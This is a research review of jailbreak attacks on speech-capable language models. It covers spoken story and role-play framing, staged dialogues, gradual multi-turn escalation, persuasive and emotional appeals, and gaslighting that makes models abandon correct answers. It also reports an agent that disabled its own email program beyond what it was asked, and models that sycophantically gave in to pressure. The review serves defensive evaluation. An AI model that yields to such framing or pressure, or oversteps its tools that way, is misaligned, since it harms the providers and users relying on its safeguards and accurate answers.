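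The narrative version combined a role with an imagined situation, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. That would take one version with a role but no fiction, and another with fiction but no role. The comparison is some evidence against the idea that the models treated the task as only writing fiction, because Feng and colleagues told the rewriting model that the assistant must actually do what was asked, not just describe a scene about it.

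On Audio Flamingo 3, by contrast, stories succeeded less often than direct speech. All three kinds of rewriting lowered the success rate by about the same amount, so the model may simply have processed longer recordings poorly. MOSS-Audio-4B resisted stories well, but it also refused 56% of harmless requests.

The judge was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model built for safety classification. It labelled an answer harmful if it contained the requested harmful material or concrete help, such as steps, code or formulas. Four graduate students checked a sample of its decisions, and their agreement was 0.858 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high for this kind of work, though borderline answers could still be labelled harmful or harmless.

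Feng and colleagues used only synthetic voices and models that anyone can download. They did not test live conversations or commercial assistants, which have extra filters. They also had no typed control, so their results show that stories work when spoken but not whether speaking them works better than typing them.

Spoken role-play is not reliable on every model either. An appendix to *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (2026) describes early trials with familiar typed prompts, including the "grandma" attack, which casts the assistant as the user's grandmother. The typed prompts worked better on Qwen2-Audio than on its underlying text model. When the researchers converted them to speech, the results were unstable, and they dropped the approach without publishing success rates.

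### Dialogues between several speakers

An attacker can also put a harmful request into a recording of a staged conversation. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents 717 such tests as part of a collection called SACRED-Bench. GPT-4o turned each harmful instruction into a script for two speakers, and text-to-speech software voiced each part. The tested model received the recording with a typed question that looked harmless by itself, such as how to make the device mentioned in the discussion.

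Success rates ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 96% for Qwen2-Audio, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.93%. Yang and colleagues counted every answer except a direct refusal as a success, including answers that misunderstood the question. They reported that 55.12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were harmful and 8.81% were misunderstandings. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, although it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 50.

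The rates are weaker evidence of the dialogue's own effect, because direct requests also succeeded often. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, typed instructions succeeded 57.96% of the time, spoken ones 65.03% and the dialogues 78.58%. The dialogue added about 14 percentage points over direct speech. Yang and colleagues did not publish the split for this model, so some of that increase could be extra misunderstanding.

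A deeper problem with counting these answers as jailbreaks is that the test partly measures whether a model will summarise harmful speech, and a summary is easier to obtain than new instructions. In the published example, one speaker asks how to fake reviews for an online shop and the other explains. The user then types a question about how to improve ratings as mentioned in the conversation, and the model's answer largely repeats what the second speaker said. Similarly, if a caller plays the bakery's assistant a recording of two bakers reciting the recipe and asks for a summary, the assistant reveals nothing new to the caller. A careful provider might still want it to decline.

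### Stories built up over several turns

A caller can also spread a story over a conversation, but length alone does not seem to help. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks that take several turns, compared direct requests with two kinds of long conversation on four models. Long conversations that did not build towards the harmful request worked about as well as asking directly. Conversations that began with safe, related topics and gradually became more sensitive worked better on every model.

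The order of prompts matters because an early refusal can derail the attempt. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) compared successful and failed conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and found that the successful ones typically began with safe prompts, with the more harmful ones coming later. The two-turn CISPA stories followed the same order.

Wang and colleagues' MUSE is the largest test of gradual build-up to include sound, though it did not test purely spoken stories. It used Crescendo, a method in which an attacking model starts with harmless questions, moves closer to the forbidden one over ten turns, and tries another angle after a refusal. In one version, the attacker typed every turn. In the other, it rotated through the forms of input the target model accepted, so some turns were synthetic speech and others were text, pictures or video. Four of the six target models accepted sound.

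| Model | Typed direct request | Crescendo, typed | Crescendo, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.5% (8.5%) | 50% (84%) | 39% (81%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 4.5% (6.5%) | 27% (83%) | 26% (79%) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.5% (1.0%) | 20% (67%) | 20% (66%) |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.0% (3.0%) | 34% (79%) | 28% (79%) |

The first figure in each cell is for full compliance, and the figure in brackets also includes partial answers that someone could still use. Gradual build-up raised both figures a lot. Rotation did not reliably raise either, so these results are no evidence that hearing part of the conversation made the models more compliant.

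A model can comply without having agreed to a role several turns earlier if the attacker can keep revising the opening request. In the same study, a method called PAIR made up to ten attempts, each time using the judge's score to write a new single request. The target model had no memory of earlier attempts. Averaged over all six models, PAIR got full compliance for 74.8% of requests, compared with 28.5% for typed Crescendo.

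The attacker's skill mattered too. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacking model on a set of 50 requests, the average rate of full compliance under Crescendo rose from 25% to 69%. So a published compliance rate for "stories" or "build-up" depends heavily on who or what writes the prompts.

### A scene or a set of instructions

Crime is an ordinary subject for fiction, so an assistant cannot solve the problem by refusing every story that includes a crime. Feng and colleagues' rules for measuring benign refusals include a request for a story whose main character uses heroin, and an assistant that declines to write it has made an error.

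Researchers usually judge whether an answer is harmful by what a reader could do with it, regardless of its tone. Feng and colleagues' judge counted fictional discussion of a harmful subject as safe if it gave no actionable guidance. Wang and colleagues similarly counted step-by-step instructions as full compliance, even when the model surrounded them with disclaimers.

A scene set in a bakery can describe the founder slapping her apprentice's hand away from the oven door, the smell of lemon and the row over who spoiled the last batch. It doesn't need the quantities, temperatures and order of steps that would let a reader bake the cake. Similarly, a thriller's readers have to believe that the burglar knows how to open the safe, but they don't have to be able to open it themselves. A user who keeps returning to exact amounts, or asks the character to correct the user's own attempt, is asking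 for more than a scene normally requires.

This test works best when the harm comes from a method, and less well when the text itself is harmful. If a swindler in a novel writes a convincing fraudulent email, anyone can copy it from the chapter and send it. Defamation and propaganda raise the same problem. A writer may have a good reason to want the full text, but the assistant can't check.

People disagree about these cases even when they can see the whole answer. Two people labelled 50 responses for Wang and colleagues, and their agreement about which ones were full compliance was only 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People also confirmed only 58% of the answers that the automatic judge had labelled as full compliance. When Wang and colleagues checked the judge against a separate safety classifier, WildGuard, most of the disagreements concerned partial answers inside fiction or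 role-play. Success rates for stories are therefore less certain than those for plain requests, and they depend heavily on how strictly "usable" is read. For typed Crescendo, counting partial answers raises the average from 28.5% to 72.6%.

A long story makes the judgement even harder. Wang and colleagues' judge assessed each response without the earlier turns. If the founder mentions the flour in one scene, the lemons in the next and the oven temperature in a third, each scene may pass as harmless fiction, even though the caller can combine them into the full recipe.

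## Pleading, guilt and pressure in the words themselves

A caller can also pressure the assistant directly, without a story, by begging, flattering, scolding or claiming to be somebody important. This pressure is in the wording, so a transcript preserves it. Experiments with typed prompts up to 2026 show that persuasive wording makes models more likely to answer requests they should refuse. They provide much less evidence about whether the emotion in the words causes this effect.

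### What each appeal offers as a reason

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, separates emotional appeals from urgency, claims of authority, and coercion (threats of bad consequences). It groups praise and reminders of past cooperation with emotional appeals. The bakery's caller could try any of these.

| Appeal | What the caller says | The reason it offers |
|---|---|---|
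| Pity | A sick aunt is longing for the cake | Refusing would hurt someone |
| Urgency | The party starts in an hour | There is no time to ask anyone else |
| Guilt | The assistant gave her the wrong opening hours yesterday | It owes her a favour |
| Flattery | No other assistant is this helpful | Helping fits the friendly conversation |
| Anger | She has asked three times and the service is useless | Helping would end the quarrel |
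| Claimed authority | The head baker has approved it | The rule does not apply to her |

If true, the claim of authority would change what the assistant should do, but the assistant cannot check it over the phone. The other appeals do not change the rule, though they may make a refusal seem unkind or the request seem ordinary.

The "grandmother" prompts of 2023 mixed pity with fiction. Typically, the user described a late grandmother who had recited some forbidden text at bedtime, and asked the chatbot to speak as her. Refusing meant denying comfort to a mourner, but the prompt also supplied a character and a harmless purpose, so its success is weak evidence that the appeal to grief worked. Developers soon blocked the best-known versions. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) excluded prompts that ChatGPT already blocked, giving a grandmother reciting Windows activation codes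 as an example.

### Typed persuasion with a control

Zeng and colleagues (2024) helped establish research on persuasive jailbreaks with *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They drew on social science to list forty persuasion techniques in thirteen groups, and built a tool that uses them to rewrite plain harmful requests, so that an attacker could produce persuasive prompts in bulk. They also pointed out that ordinary users may try to persuade a chatbot without realising it.

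A persuasive prompt also differs from a plain request in length and detail, so a fair test needs a control that differs only in persuasion. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) wrote such pairs for the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence. In the persuasive prompt for authority, the user said a famous AI developer had assured them that the model would help. The control attributed the assurance to a man who knew nothing about AI.

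Researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to make a restricted substance. They ran every prompt 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. The model complied 33.3% of the time with the control prompts and 72.0% of the time with the persuasive versions.

In May 2026, the same team published a larger test, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. All three models worked through a problem in writing before answering. Across 126,000 typed conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

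The table gives the results by principle. The 2025 figures are for the insult alone.

| Principle | Insult, 2025: control | Insult, 2025: persuasive | Drugs, 2026: control | Drugs, 2026: persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert is involved) | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment (a milder request comes first) | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking (praise) | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (the user has done a favour) | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
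| Scarcity (time is short) | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof (others do the same) | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (a bond such as family) | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

Thousands of repetitions give precise figures for these particular prompts, but each study tested only one pattern of wording per principle. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the principles, because each principle's effect varied a good deal with how they phrased it. The direction of the effects is more certain than their size. Even if each pair counts as only one observation, all seven would rise by chance once in 128 tries, and all seven rose in both studies.

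The baseline of 35.3% is not a typical failure rate for these models, because the team first tested many substances and kept those that the models neither always refused nor always explained. A prompt cannot raise a rate that is already 100% and may not shift one at zero. The insult is an odd test of safety because calling a willing user a jerk harms nobody, and several of the prompts said that the user didn't mind.

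Persuasion raised compliance by 16 percentage points in the 2026 study, compared with nearly 40 in the 2025 study. Meincke and colleagues say the effect was larger in 2025 because the earlier model was smaller and did not reason before answering, and because the insult was an easier request. The second explanation looks weak, because persuasion had almost the same effect on both of the earlier requests. Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025) reports that compliance rose by 38 points for the drug request, from 38.5% to 76.5%, and by 39 points for the insult. The newer models may be harder to persuade, but the researchers also changed the substances and rewrote the prompts, so it is impossible to tell from the two studies how much of the difference comes from the models.

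Models sometimes identified the tactic in their written reasoning, as when one wrote in the flattery test that the user was trying to "butter me up". The flattering prompts still got more compliance overall than their controls.

In the 2025 unity pair, the control and persuasive prompts both opened with the user confiding that few people understood how they were thinking and feeling. GPT-4o mini gave the insult 19% of the time when the user simply asked for it, but only 2% of the time when the request followed this confession alone. The published reply to the control offers sympathy and asks whether the user wants to talk. Compliance rose to 47% when the user added that the model did understand and felt like family. Sounding lonely seems to have made the model respond more protectively, at least when the request was for an insult. A plea can therefore backfire if it suggests that the user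 is vulnerable.

### Persuasive prompts read aloud

In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested persuasive wording in speech. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 246 harmful requests in 40 persuasive ways, using Zeng and colleagues' techniques. They then gave the rewrites to 12 audio-language models, both as text and read aloud by Google's text-to-speech software in its default voice. The table gives attack success rates for the two commercial models and the average for all 12.

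| Model | Plain, typed | Persuasive, typed | Plain, spoken | Persuasive, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.8% | 74.4% | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1% | 77.6% | 5.7% | 83.7% |
| Average of 12 models | 17.0% | 86.3% | 21.5% | 90.4% |

Reading the prompts aloud clearly did not make them less effective. The increase in success rate from plain to persuasive requests is much harder to interpret, because the persuasive rates are best-of-N scores, which count a request as successful if any of its 40 versions worked, while each plain request was tried only once.

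GPT-4o Audio's published spoken rate of 82.9% doesn't show how often the average version worked. If all 40 versions worked for every request counted as a success, the average version would succeed 82.9% of the time. If only one of the 40 worked for each of those requests, the average version would succeed about 2.1% of the time (82.9/40), less often than the plain request. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

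The rate also combines all the techniques. Zeng and colleagues' list covers much more than emotion, and Peng and colleagues do not report separate rates for emotional appeals, such as pity, and other techniques, such as appeals to evidence. Their results show that a persistent attacker with a varied stock of persuasive prompts can usually find one that works on these older models.

The most successful attack in the same study, AdvWave, used emotion more openly. GPT-4o rewrote each request for up to 30 rounds, guided by its own scores of the responses, and software then turned the result into speech. The rewriting instructions recommend emotional manipulation and include a sample in which the assistant plays a writer whose children will lose their home unless the writer finishes a book. According to a note beside it, the sample appeals to the model's empathy. But the sample also provides a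 role, a story and an assurance that nobody will use the text, and the instructions advise disguising sensitive words. AdvWave's average success rate of 96.2% therefore cannot be credited to guilt.

Song and colleagues had 1,495 typed jailbreaks read aloud in 118 synthetic voices, and they too report no separate result for persuasion. Their scoring would also be a poor way to judge emotional appeals, because they counted an attack as successful unless the reply contained a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I can't". If a caller pleads for the lemon cake recipe and the assistant kindly suggests buying a cake for the aunt instead, without using a refusal phrase, this rule would record a success even though the assistant revealed nothing from the recipe. The problem affects their data, because they found that GPT-4o often sidestepped requests with vague, neutral remarks.

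### Giving way on a fact

Pressure can also make an assistant abandon a correct answer. Suppose the bakery's assistant correctly says the shop closes at five. An angry caller insists it closes at six, and the assistant apologises and agrees. The caller may make a wasted trip, but the assistant hasn't given away anything it was supposed to protect.

An assistant that gives out the recipe breaks a rule that applies whatever the caller believes. This is a different failure from agreeing about the closing time, where the assistant accepts the caller's word over its own information. That is sometimes sensible, since callers do know things that assistants don't. A model could easily agree about the closing time and still refuse to give out the recipe, so testing for one failure does not measure the other.

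Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Gaslighting Attacks Against Speech Large Language Models*, tested only the first. Gaslighting means contradicting people until they doubt their own judgement. The researchers gave five models 10,740 recordings, each with a typed multiple-choice question about, for example, a speaker's emotion, the content of a spoken passage, or whether a sound was a cough or a sneeze. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers told it in a typed message that it was wrong or might be, so tone of voice played no part in the pressure.

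The messages came in five styles: anger, sarcasm, polite doubt, appeal to authority (a claim that a professor had given another answer), and a distracting argument that the model didn't need to listen to the audio. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, calculated from the published scores with the five question sets weighted equally.

| Model | Anger | Sarcasm | Polite doubt | Authority | Distraction |
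|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 22 | 25 | 21 | 39 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 24 | 29 | 41 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 62 | 24 | 61 | 64 | 33 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 39 | 12 | 42 | 44 | 34 |
| DiVA | 27 | 30 | 27 | 31 | 33 |
| **Average** | **35** | **23** | **36** | **44** | **31** |

The overall average in this table is about 34 points, but Wu and colleagues report 24.3%, so the pattern is safer to rely on than the exact size.

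On average, the angry message lowered accuracy no more than the politely doubtful one, and on any single model it lowered accuracy by at most three points more. The wording of the published examples suggests that the models changed their answers because they were pointed to another option, not because the user was hostile. The angry, doubtful and authoritative messages all say that another option is, or may be, right, and the angry one asks outright for a different choice. The sarcastic message, which was the least effective on average, mocks the answer without proposing another. A model that follows an instruction to choose again must abandon its correct answer, whatever the user's tone. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy at recognising emotions fell from 57% to 1% after three of the five messages, probably because it was following an instruction rather than reassessing its answer.

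Noise made the models easier to sway. When Wu and colleagues added hiss to recordings of coughs, sneezes and similar sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell further, especially under polite doubt and claimed authority. They measured these losses against clean recordings, so the hiss itself may account for part of them.

Wu and colleagues' gaslighting benchmark used one follow-up message per question, and none of the questions asked for anything harmful. It therefore cannot show that prolonged deception weakens a model's alignment (its training to behave safely), although Feng and colleagues cite it as evidence of this in their comparison of spoken attacks.

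Other tests of contradiction suggest that the weakness is general but varies widely between models. *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025) contradicted correct answers from o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three models that reason before answering. Their accuracy fell by between 25.6 and 28.8 points on average across three collections of questions. In *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026), which used questions about videos, Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 66.9% to 61.0%, while the open model Qwen3-VL fell from 65.8% to 23.7%. Part of each drop was chance, because models choose their words partly at random and may change an answer without any pressure. With the randomness turned off, Gemini lost 3.7 points instead of 5.9, and Qwen lost 33.8 instead of 42.1.

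The video study also compared two emotional messages, and in one set of results the harsher one worked less well. Qwen3-VL gave up 82.6% of its correct answers when the user sounded disappointed and 4.6% when the user was shocked by a basic mistake. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 9.8% and 2.6%. The disappointed message stated that the answer was wrong, while the shocked one only implied it, so the clearer contradiction again had more effect than the stronger emotion.

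### Guilt aimed at an agent that can act

An assistant that can run programs and send messages may give in to pressure by taking an action, which doesn't fit neatly under either wrong answers or harmful ones. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six text-based agents a computer each and connected them to email and the chat service Discord. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5, and could change any file in their workspace, including their own memory and operating instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them.

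One case concerns guilt, blame and gaslighting aimed at a single agent. Such pressure might produce an apology in a chat window, but an agent with these powers can also try to make amends, and may do so badly. In another case, an agent in a conflict over confidentiality had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program, and nobody reliably checked that the secret was gone.

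These are single episodes. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out what could go wrong, and one example is enough to show that. They did not repeat the conversations without the guilt, so a calm request might have had the same result. They also report that the agent rejected an attempt at social engineering, the kind of manipulation fraudsters use on people. All the exchanges were in writing, so the study provides no evidence about voice assistants.

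### Feeling or context

One of the two main explanations for why a plea would work is that models learned from people to respond to social pressure. Human writing is full of people, real and fictional, who soften when someone begs or flatters them, and the people who rate answers during training prefer polite, cooperative ones. This explanation does not require a model to feel anything. Meincke and colleagues find it the most plausible, but say they do not know exactly why persuasion works.

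On the other account, an appeal works by adding claims, true or false, that make the request look legitimate. Mentioning a sick aunt explains why somebody would want the recipe, and mentioning a head baker's approval explains why she may have it. Feng and colleagues interpret their results on stories similarly, arguing that a plausible context exploits a model's habit of following instructions better than a bare demand does.

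The accounts differ on appeals that carry feeling but no justification. Such appeals should still have some effect if models respond to social pressure, but none if they respond only to context.

Two of the 2026 pairs come close to this test. In the praise pair, both versions implied that the model had explained such chemistry before, but only the flattering one thanked it for doing so clearly. In the reciprocity pair, the user supplied instructions for a related substance, either as a photograph or copied out by hand. Gratitude and extra effort each raised compliance by seven points, though neither makes a drug recipe more legitimate. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain with the context account.

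The larger effects did not come from emotion alone. Social proof added 19 points. The user said that students commonly look for different ways to make the substance, which makes the question sound like coursework. Commitment added 36 points with no emotional language. The user asked about an easier substance first, so the conversation already contained one set of instructions before the real request. Even urgency added nine points without appealing to sympathy. The 2026 version was a request in computer code with a field showing that the system would soon restart.

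The effect of family ties is harder to explain. In the 2026 unity pair, the model played a chemistry student, and either the student's sister or a stranger asked how to make a controlled drug. The model answered the sister 45% of the time and the stranger 23%. Affection for the sister may explain the gap, but a student also knows much more about a sister than about a woman who walks up with that question, and suspicion of the stranger would produce the same gap. Both versions were short scenes, so the fictional frame cannot explain the difference.

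On this evidence, context probably accounts for most of the effect, and social cues that don't justify the request account for a smaller part. The evidence for that smaller part comes from praise and obligation, because none of the controlled experiments gives a figure for pity or guilt.

The bakery could fill the gap by testing four versions of the same call. In the first, the caller asks for the recipe. In the second, she adds that she has had a dreadful week and is close to tears, which has no bearing on whether she may have it. In the third, she calmly says that she checks recipes for an allergy clinic. In the fourth, she says both. Comparing the second and third calls with the first would show the separate effects of distress and of a reason. If the fourth call succeeded more often than those two effects would predict, the distress would be making the reason more convincing.

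## The same request typed and spoken

A fair test of the effect of speech itself gives one model the same words as text and as audio read in a neutral voice, with the same number of attempts and the same judge. Speech is likely to make much difference only in end-to-end models, because the language model in a cascaded system receives text either way.

Published gaps between typed and spoken requests range from almost nothing to 37 percentage points, and some models refuse spoken requests more often than typed ones. Few of the comparisons keep everything else the same.

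### An instruction that came with the recording

In an early comparison, *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) used Google's text-to-speech software to read 350 harmful questions aloud. They gave each question five times to each of five audio-language models, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers. They report that the four open models gave a harmful answer in at least one of the five attempts for an average of 69% of the spoken questions. When every attempt is counted separately, the average is 51%.

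Each recording came with a typed instruction to produce detailed steps, so it differed from a plain typed question in both the use of speech and the added instruction. The researchers also ran a fairer control, giving the model the same instruction and the question as text labelled as the content of a recording. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Typed question | Typed, with instruction | Spoken, with instruction |
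|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.5% | 19.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.6% | 10.9% | 28.1% |
| SALMONN-7B | 24.0% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.9% | 62.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

On the four open models, the instruction raised the average from 19% to 36%, and speech raised it from 36% to 51%. The instruction therefore accounts for about half of what looks like an effect of speech. The effect of speech itself varied widely by model, adding 37 points on Qwen-Audio and 17 on Qwen2-Audio, but only two and six on the SALMONN models. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, speech raised the number of harmful answers from roughly two to eight in 1,750 attempts.

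Even the fairer control doesn't account for the fact that a recording without words can change an answer. When Yang and colleagues typed the harmful question and attached a few seconds of silence or random noise, the share of questions that Qwen-Audio answered harmfully changed by up to 33 points. Some of the 37-point gap may therefore come from receiving audio of any kind. A better typed control would include a silent recording.

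### Small averages and uneven models

Peng and colleagues' JALMBench found a much smaller gap for plain requests, averaging 4.5 points across 12 models. On GPT-4o Audio, harmful answers rose from two to eight out of 246 requests. Even if no request switched the other way, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about once in 32 comparisons. The rise on Gemini 2.0 Flash, from ten to 14, is even weaker evidence.

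In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether jailbreaks written for typed chat still work when software reads them aloud. They tried three methods on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The first was Zeng and colleagues' persuasive rewriting. The second, AutoDAN-Turbo, is a program that explores strategies on its own. The third, ReNeLLM, nests the request inside another task and depends on detailed formatting.

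The table shows the harmfulness score of the answers to spoken prompts divided by the score for the same prompts typed. A value of 1 means reading the prompt aloud made no difference to the score.

| Model | Persuasion | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| InteractiveOmni-8B | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

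ReNeLLM's score fell the most on every model when its prompts were spoken, probably because text-to-speech software cannot pronounce formatting. Persuasive prompts are ordinary sentences and lost little when spoken, except on InteractiveOmni, where their score dropped from 0.83 to 0.35. That drop accounts for almost all of the fall in their average score, from 0.82 typed to 0.72 spoken. On GPT-4o's audio model, the typed and spoken scores were nearly equal.

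The choice of synthetic voice hardly mattered. Chen and colleagues converted the persuasive prompts to speech using five voices, three speeds and three text-to-speech programs, and the ratio on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B stayed between 1.00 and 1.05. A neutral reading is therefore a fairly stable control, at least on that model.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Mishearing can make a model look more or less dangerous, depending on how the researcher counts the responses. Suppose 100 people type a request for the lemon cake recipe and another 100 say it aloud. The bakery's assistant understands all the typed requests but only 80 of the spoken ones. It refuses 95% of the requests it understands. When it misunderstands a request, it responds harmlessly about something else.

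| | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Requests understood | 100 | 80 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 |
| Recipes given away | 5 | 4 |
| Irrelevant answers | 0 | 20 |
| "Successes" if every answer without a refusal counts | 5 | 24 |

The assistant is equally careful in both cases, giving recipes for 5% of the requests it understands. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase would make it seem nearly five times as vulnerable when requests are spoken, while counting recipes without adjusting for comprehension would make speech seem slightly safer. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) similarly adjusts its attack success and refusal rates for comprehension.

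Chen and colleagues' results for requests without a jailbreak follow the same pattern. The success rate, measured by counting refusal phrases, was 0.10 for typed requests and 0.26 for spoken ones. The harmfulness score was nearly the same for both, at 0.04 typed and 0.05 spoken, so most of the extra spoken successes must have been answers of little use.

The researchers also tested other models with persuasive prompts that had already worked on Qwen3-Omni. On InteractiveOmni, the phrase count, which is the share of replies without a stock refusal, rose from 0.97 for typed prompts to 1.00 for spoken ones. Its harmfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.40. The drop seems to come from the model losing track of a long recording, not from greater caution in speech.

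The two measures differ most on the CISPA stories of 2024. Chen and colleagues ran that attack, with their own 100 requests, on GPT-4o's audio model, which does process sound directly. The attack succeeded 56% of the time when judged by refusal phrases, but its harmfulness score was 0.03. The original researchers used different questions and judged the answers by hand, so comparing the two studies can't show how much less effective the stories became. Still, a score of 0.03 gives little sign that they worked on this later model.

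The same problem affects comparisons between models. In Yang and colleagues' test, SALMONN-7B gave harmful answers to 33% of the plain typed questions, counting the best of five attempts, compared with 68% for Vicuna, the text-only model it is built on. The researchers attributed this apparent gain in safety to SALMONN-7B's many irrelevant answers. It began its harmful and harmless replies in much the same way, as if it were trying to answer everything and often failing.

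### How a refusal gets from text to speech

A typical end-to-end model starts as a language model that works only with text. Chen and colleagues describe how developers add audio input, using Qwen2.5-Omni as an example. An audio encoder turns the sound into a sequence of numbers, and a projector converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. Developers first train these new parts while keeping the language model unchanged, so that spoken words are represented similarly to their written equivalents. They then train everything together on text and audio.

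Neither stage has to include examples of refusals. If the bakery's assistant learned from text to protect the recipe, it will refuse a spoken request only if its internal representation of the speech is close enough to that of the typed request for the text training to apply.

Chen and colleagues put a limit on how far the typed and spoken results can differ:

|P(harmful answer | spoken) − P(harmful answer | typed)| ≤ √(δ/2)

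Here δ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the model's internal representations of spoken and typed prompts are. It is zero when the two match exactly. For persuasive prompts on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the researchers estimated δ at 0.02, so the two probabilities can differ by at most √0.01, or 0.10. On InteractiveOmni they estimated 2.93, which puts the limit above 1. A limit that high doesn't constrain the difference, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A cascade with a perfect transcript has a δ of zero.

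The "curse" in the study's title is that when δ is small, a jailbreak that works in text must also work in speech. The same inequality applies to refusals. If a model reliably refuses a typed request and represents the spoken version almost identically, it must nearly always refuse the spoken version too. Better speech understanding makes the model respond more similarly to typed and spoken requests, so whether it improves safety depends on how the model behaves in text.

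The researchers found some support for the protective half. They trained simple detectors to recognise harmful requests from a model's internal representations of text, then applied them to speech. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the detector's F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) fell only from 0.79 on text to 0.77 on speech. On InteractiveOmni, which had the poorer match between text and speech, it fell from 0.80 to 0.62.

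The study uses a classifier to estimate δ and compares the estimates for only four models. A small δ is enough for typed and spoken behaviour to match, but they can match for other reasons.

Turning a text model into an audio model can also weaken its refusals of typed questions. In Yang and colleagues' test, the text-only Qwen model gave harmful answers to 7% of typed questions that came with the instruction. Qwen-Audio, which builds on that model, gave harmful answers to 19% of the same questions when they were typed and 57% when they were spoken.

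A map of Qwen-Audio's internal representations suggests why. Harmful and harmless questions formed fairly separate groups when typed but were mixed together when spoken. Apparently, the model could understand a spoken question well enough to answer it but lost the distinction that would have triggered a refusal. In Qwen2-Audio, harmful and harmless spoken questions remained separate, though the gap was narrower than in text. Such maps reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they are only tentative evidence for this explanation.

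Later training can weaken safety further, even when the material is harmless. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) compares training two models on recordings and on transcripts of the same harmless samples. In Audio Flamingo 3, training on the recordings weakened the internal signal associated with refusing, while training on the transcripts left it intact. The study attributes this to the model's projector, which places speech far from the region where the model learned to refuse. Audio Flamingo 3 also had the highest success rate for plain spoken requests in Feng and colleagues' test of ten models, though that test had no typed control.

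Qwen2.5-Omni's internal representations of speech and text overlap. Training on either transcripts or recordings weakened the model's refusal signal, and transcripts weakened it more. This suggests that when text and speech match closely, damage to refusals is likely to show up in both, and the match does not make refusals harder to damage.

### Commercial models in 2026

The two largest recent comparisons seem to conflict. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented requests in English and Chinese as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. Models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, and the Gemini models refused more often in speech. But with speech, models often protected secrets such as account numbers less well. They were also often less fair when asked to choose between two people who differed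 only in a trait such as sex.

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026), which used 26 human voices in five European languages, found that spoken requests made models' weaknesses worse. In the spoken version, a person read out the harmful content and a short typed question followed. In the typed version, the whole request was text, accompanied by a recording of silence or background noise. Including a recording in both versions controls for the effect of attaching audio, but the versions still differ in how they divide the request between sound and text.

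The studies may disagree partly because they tested different topics. Nearly a third of the prompts in RedVox concern stereotypes, such as whether women are less logical than men, and these drew the most borderline answers. *VoxSafeBench* also found that models responded less fairly to speech than to text. A model can refuse requests for weapons just as firmly in speech as in text, but agree more readily with prejudiced statements when they are spoken.

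Savoldi and colleagues tested eight models, including two versions of Gemini 3.1 and GPT-realtime-2, a commercial OpenAI model for live speech. These three each gave unsafe answers to at most 3.1% of prompts, typed and spoken together, while the open model Voxtral did so about a quarter of the time. GPT-realtime-2 was the safest of the eight, but the judge, GPT-5.5, labelled 9.9% of its answers "safe by accident", meaning they were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the prompt. A better version might understand those prompts and either refuse or comply.

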